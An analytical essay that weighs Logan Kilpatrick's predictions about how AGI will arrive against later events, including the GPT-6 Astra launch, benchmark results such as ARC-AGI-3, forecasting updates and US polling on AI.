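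A few people are already persuaded that AGI has arrived. The novelist Robin Sloan, in *Winter Garden*, suggested that people should declare its arrival, because AI companies may prefer a goal that keeps receding. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Sloan's reasoning in January. Sloan argued that training on an enormous amount of human writing had enabled language models to do a vast range of things, unlike earlier systems such as AlphaGo, which played the board game Go. He did call the result a "product" when he congratulated the industry on it, but the generality of the trained models convinced him, and he did not require that memory be solved first.

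If Kilpatrick is right about how AI spreads, a single AGI moment is also less likely. He had told Rachitsky that people would soon find GPT-5 normal. If Search, email and phones all get a little more capable every month, people may get used to each improvement and never feel that AGI has arrived.

### If models absorb the harness

Kilpatrick's argument is hardest to reconcile with his own prediction that models will absorb much of what harnesses do. In the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he said that everyone was rushing to build harnesses because they thought the advantage lay there, but he expected models to have "digested a bunch of that" within 12 months. In a Cognitive Revolution episode a few weeks earlier, he described this as "the model eats the scaffolding". If models absorb whatever products add, AGI could turn out to be a model after all.

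NotebookLM, a Google research tool, can turn documents into a podcast-style conversation. In 2025 Kilpatrick told Labenz that this had originally taken 14 steps, mostly calls to Gemini, but now took four because the models had improved. He advised companies to build the scaffolding they needed but to make sure they could remove it later.

A decent defence of his position starts with his remark to Sequoia Capital that scaffolding is often a couple of steps ahead of what the model can do natively. If that stays true, somebody will get to AGI first by building a product around a model that isn't quite good enough on its own, and a later model will manage without the scaffolding. AGI would then be a product for perhaps a year, which is enough to make his prediction correct.

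Kilpatrick relied more on another answer, which was to use "the model" in a newer, broader sense that includes search, a place to run code, other tools that Google hosts, and the harness itself. This conflates two ways a model can absorb the software around it. With NotebookLM, the model got better, so Google could delete most of the steps. When Google hosts a search tool or a harness and sells it as part of Gemini, the software still exists, and the main change is that Google runs it instead of the customer.

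This answer redefines the claim without successfully defending it. If a model includes tools, a harness and perhaps memory, the claim is about little more than the interface. The claim is true if a model is just the weights, but it is then hardly worth arguing about, because weights can't do anything until software runs them.

His illustration with the 50% improvements implied a more interesting claim that falls between these two, which is that most of the remaining work toward AGI is engineering around the model. But Kilpatrick doesn't always talk as if he believes this. He told Sequoia Capital that a model isn't really general if it can't work in another company's harness. In the Cognitive Revolution episode he called that kind of failure a sign of "jagged intelligence", meaning that a model is strong at some things and oddly weak at others. In both remarks he treats generality as a property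 of the model, regardless of the product around it.

In both interviews he also asked for someone to build a "Harness Bench", a benchmark of how well different models work in different harnesses. He wanted to know which models adapt best, but the results would also test his argument. Researchers could run one model in ten harnesses, then ten models in one harness, and see whether changing the harness or the model made more difference. If the harness mattered more, that would be good evidence that AGI depends on the product. If the best models did well in almost any harness, the product would mostly be a way for people to find out what the model can do.

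## His claims about speed, and how his predictions compare with 2026

Kilpatrick has not given a year or a probability for AGI in his main interviews or in the posts the press has quoted. He says instead that progress is fast, that some ability is within reach, or that a product will get us to AGI "in the short term".

In June 2025, Labenz asked Kilpatrick on Cognitive Revolution whether AI would replace him in the next two to five years. Kilpatrick said he wasn't worried. He expected work to change somewhat, but thought people would still want to hear from other people, and he looked forward to another 500 or 600 episodes of Labenz's show over the same period. His answer may suggest that he didn't expect AGI by 2027, but it is weak evidence because it was part of a friendly goodbye.

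He also said in that conversation that AI companies had already made the easiest improvements and that improving models would only get harder, yet he expected the pace of innovation to keep increasing. Both can be true if effort grows faster than difficulty. Suppose the next advance takes twice as much work as the last one, but companies work four times as fast because they have more money, more chips and help from AI. The advance would then arrive in half the time. His expectation therefore depends a good deal on how much AI helps with AI research.

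In September 2026 Kilpatrick interviewed Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief AI architect. Google's *Be in the know of what's next* says Kavukcuoglu reflects in the episode on the path from DeepMind's early research to Gemini and on what it means to build AGI at Google. The description gives no date for AGI, and the views it summarizes are Kavukcuoglu's, so it adds no prediction by Kilpatrick.

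The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, does give dates and revises them in public. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group moved its dates only slightly in its next update.

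These forecasts may be badly wrong, and it isn't reassuring that Kokotajlo moved his date by more than a year in about three months. But anyone can check his forecast in mid-2028, which they can't do with Kilpatrick's "short term" because he gives no date.

### The video game forecast

Kilpatrick did give a date for a smaller prediction. In October 2025 he posted that everyone would be able to "vibe code" video games by the end of that year, meaning they could make games by telling an AI what they want instead of writing the code. He had some evidence for this, since about 20% of the apps people were building in AI Studio at the time were games.

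Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital asked him in June 2026 whether his prediction had come true. "It feels close," he said. Nobody could vibe code the next *Call of Duty* yet, and smaller games were unpolished too. A coding agent can write a game's rules, but the game also needs character art, which the models weren't very good at making, and it has to be reliable and worth replaying.

So the forecast failed, and by his own account it still hadn't quite come true more than five months after the deadline. Counting simple games would make it correct, but people were already vibe coding those when he posted, so it would have predicted little.

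Sonya Huang then asked how long it would be before a random person with a good idea could make a really fun game. "I want to say this year," Kilpatrick said. He thought somebody who knew how to make a great game had to build the right scaffolding around the models, and that the models themselves weren't the problem, though he allowed that some of their abilities might fall slightly short and need more weeks or months.

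Kilpatrick makes the same argument about game-building tools as he does about AGI, that the models are nearly good enough and somebody has to build the product. A good game-building tool is far easier to make than AGI, and start-ups were already working on it, but eight months after his post he was still waiting for one that worked for most people. If AGI depends on somebody combining the right components, that could take years.

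In the same interview, Sonya Huang said big companies were telling her that agents only really worked for coding. Kilpatrick thought this depended on what counts as working, but predicted that companies would notice agents in other kinds of work before the end of 2026. He wished somebody would measure how long the average agent runs on a task, which would help test that prediction.

### Superhuman at some things first

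Sonya Huang recalled that Kilpatrick had earlier defined "narrow superintelligence" as a system that could build anything with code, at a level where people can't compete, and she asked him whether AI had got there. He said coding was now so good that it "kind of" felt that way, but that it depended on how you measured it.

By that definition, AI hadn't reached narrow superintelligence in coding, because a system that can build anything with code could build *Call of Duty*, and he said a little later that AI couldn't. Chess is a clearer case of narrow superintelligence, because the best programs beat the best people almost every time.

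Reece, a professional programmer, wrote in *Reaching AGI* (2026) that within a year AI had gone from helping him code to writing better code than he can. Kilpatrick said that he used to have ideas slightly beyond his reach, and that he now feels he ought to make each one more ambitious. Both describe a very fast and capable assistant that still needs someone to decide what to build.

Asked which fields would come next, Kilpatrick said progress would be fastest where answers are easier to verify, and suggested maths, finance and perhaps science. The training of reasoning models has shown that the principle is sound, but it should put maths well ahead of the other two. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, whereas an investment strategy that made money last year may just have been lucky, and a drug trial takes years.

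He also named science because he wanted AI to do obviously good things early, so that people would see what it could be for. That is a hope about the order of events, and it doesn't make what he said about science easier to check.

Kilpatrick expected AI to become superhuman in several fields before it was general, and called the result "jagged superintelligence". This helps explain why AGI might arrive without much drama. If AI is already superhuman at programming and maths, the release that makes it general may fix only a few remaining weaknesses, such as remembering what a customer asked for last month.

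But it also means that by the time the first AGI caught up with people at their last few strengths, it would be far ahead of them at nearly everything else. That is close to what people usually mean by superintelligence, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to have a few years to get used to AGI before superintelligence arrives. Kilpatrick didn't draw that conclusion, though it follows fairly directly from what he said.

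### AI that speeds up AI research

Sonya Huang also asked whether a good enough coding model would speed up AI research, leading to better models that would speed it up again. "It seems obvious that that's true," Kilpatrick said, but added that he might have drunk too much Kool-Aid.

His evidence came from products, where Google teams were using coding agents to build apps, including a Gemini app for the Mac, faster than any team at the company had before. He said the signs were still early for the models themselves. A person still had to decide on the large training runs, because nobody wants to commit 10,000 of Google's AI chips to a job that doesn't make sense.

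He had explained this on Cognitive Revolution in May 2026. Labenz mentioned that OpenAI planned to have an automated research intern later that year and a full AI researcher by early 2028, and asked whether Google DeepMind had similar milestones. Neither guest named one. Doshi said that Gemini already did a lot of work on improving Gemini, and that the colleague who leads safety and alignment had recently run a set of experiments on the model from her phone while in a hot tub. Kilpatrick was more cautious. He didn't think an AI intern could realistically start large training runs by itself in the short to medium term, because a run in the wrong direction wastes a huge amount of money and takes chips away from human researchers.

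He is probably right that people will sign off on the largest training runs, but this matters less than it seems to. A person can approve a run in an afternoon, and research can still go much faster if AI has thought of the idea, written the code and run hundreds of small experiments to test it. Somebody who approves a plan without time to check it is also only nominally in control. The shortage of chips is a better reason to expect limits, because it slows the small experiments too.

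### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On a call with reporters, its president, Greg Brockman, said he would leave it to readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he added, as Reece reported. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, went further and said AGI had arrived. Neither was a neutral judge, because Brockman was selling the model and Huang sells the chips that AI companies use.

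AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman had agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled. He had also praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test it could pass or fail, but he did not offer such a test for Astra.

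Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies' claims, rejected Jensen Huang's claim. He pointed to ten very different tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had proposed. They had said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence that an AI was general.

The AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, compared Astra's results with tests researchers have proposed since the Turing test. It found that nobody had tested Astra on some of the abilities those tests cover. One such test, the coffee test, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so software without a body automatically fails.

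The most useful evidence came from the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 in 2024. Its newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, so it has to experiment to work out the goal and how the environment behaves, then plan its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

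The harness sends the model many requests over the course of a game. If the model's earlier reasoning disappears between requests, it presumably has to work out the rules and its plan again each time from the record of what happened, and it may get them wrong.

Changing the surrounding software made a 37-point difference, which is good evidence for Kilpatrick's view that the system around a model matters. But the adapter only stopped the harness from discarding what Astra had already worked out; it didn't give Astra a new ability. Kilpatrick's own standard is that a general model should work in anybody's harness, so the lower score counts too. The foundation warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

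OpenAI's other reported results for Astra look jagged. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate ordinary computer software. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one test may be harder than another. Maths seems to be ahead, as Kilpatrick's principle implies. But Astra scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it works at a computer's command line and a program can check the result, so being easy to check doesn't guarantee a high score.

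Kilpatrick told Labenz in 2025 that he expected people to disagree about whether a very good model was AGI, and they did. But he thought a product built around the model would be what convinced many of them. Brockman and Jensen Huang made their claims about a named model, and neither based his claim on memory or a new kind of product.

His earlier prediction that AGI would look a lot like a product release also fits if Brockman is right, since Astra arrived with a version number, a press call and a list of benchmark scores. But this was easy to get right, because AI companies announce nearly everything that way. If Brockman is wrong, Astra was an ordinary product release and is not evidence of how AGI will arrive.

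Within days of the launch, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it. The result is striking for maths and supports the idea that AI will advance first in fields where results can be checked. It fits less well with Kilpatrick's doubt that companies would keep their best models to themselves, since OpenAI's best model for maths was unavailable to customers.

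### Similar options on the market

Kilpatrick's prediction that similar options would reach the market within a short time has held up better. On Cognitive Revolution in June 2025, Labenz noted that the leading companies kept launching very similar products close together, first reasoning models and then coding agents, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all just released.

A year later, in the Sequoia Capital interview, Sonya Huang said many of her developer friends had long used Anthropic's Claude, but OpenAI's Codex had become so good that they were now split about evenly between the two. She didn't hear of many using Gemini. Kilpatrick replied that in December, after Google released Gemini 3, people were saying Google had won, and that the story changed over the holidays as attention moved to coding agents. Programmers who switch that easily do have similar tools to choose from, though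 this is only one investor's impression of her friends. His prediction was also about AGI, and until people agree that somebody has built it, nobody can measure how long rivals take to catch up.

In the 2025 interview, Labenz asked whether the leading companies would keep competing on the same benchmarks. Kilpatrick guessed that they would diverge as progress got harder and each company relied on its own strengths. He imagined Anthropic focusing only on coding, though he doubted it would. A year later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all still building general models and competing for the same programmers.

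The leading companies do differ in ways that matter to customers. Labenz observed on Cognitive Revolution in May 2026 that Google was leading with Flash, its fast and cheap model, while Anthropic and OpenAI competed more on capability. Doshi explained that people using Search or the Gemini app won't wait, and that when a change slows the model down, Google sees the effect in live experiments even if the answers are much better. Kilpatrick's guess was partly right, but he also imagined companies giving up on general models to specialise, and the leaders haven't done that.

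His explanation to Labenz of why companies launch similar things at around the same time has held up better. He said that once one company shows an idea works, it looks obvious to the others, and none of them wants to seem behind. He thought launches on the same day were mostly chance, because no large company can release a model at an hour's notice.

### Whether the public noticed

Americans were uneasy about AI in the autumn of 2026, though people might be expected to show little concern if AGI is just another product release. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), a poll published a month after the Astra launch, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026)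 compared five surveys and found this pattern in all of them. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These polls cover only the United States, and they don't show that people noticed Astra in particular or thought it was AGI. But they fit badly with Kilpatrick's contrast between a turning point in history and a product release, because many people seem to think they are living through a turning point while companies keep releasing products.

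People can get used to each new model and still dislike where AI is going. In his post the day after the launch, Reece hardly cared whether Astra or some later model counted as AGI. He also wrote that AI had completely upended his career.
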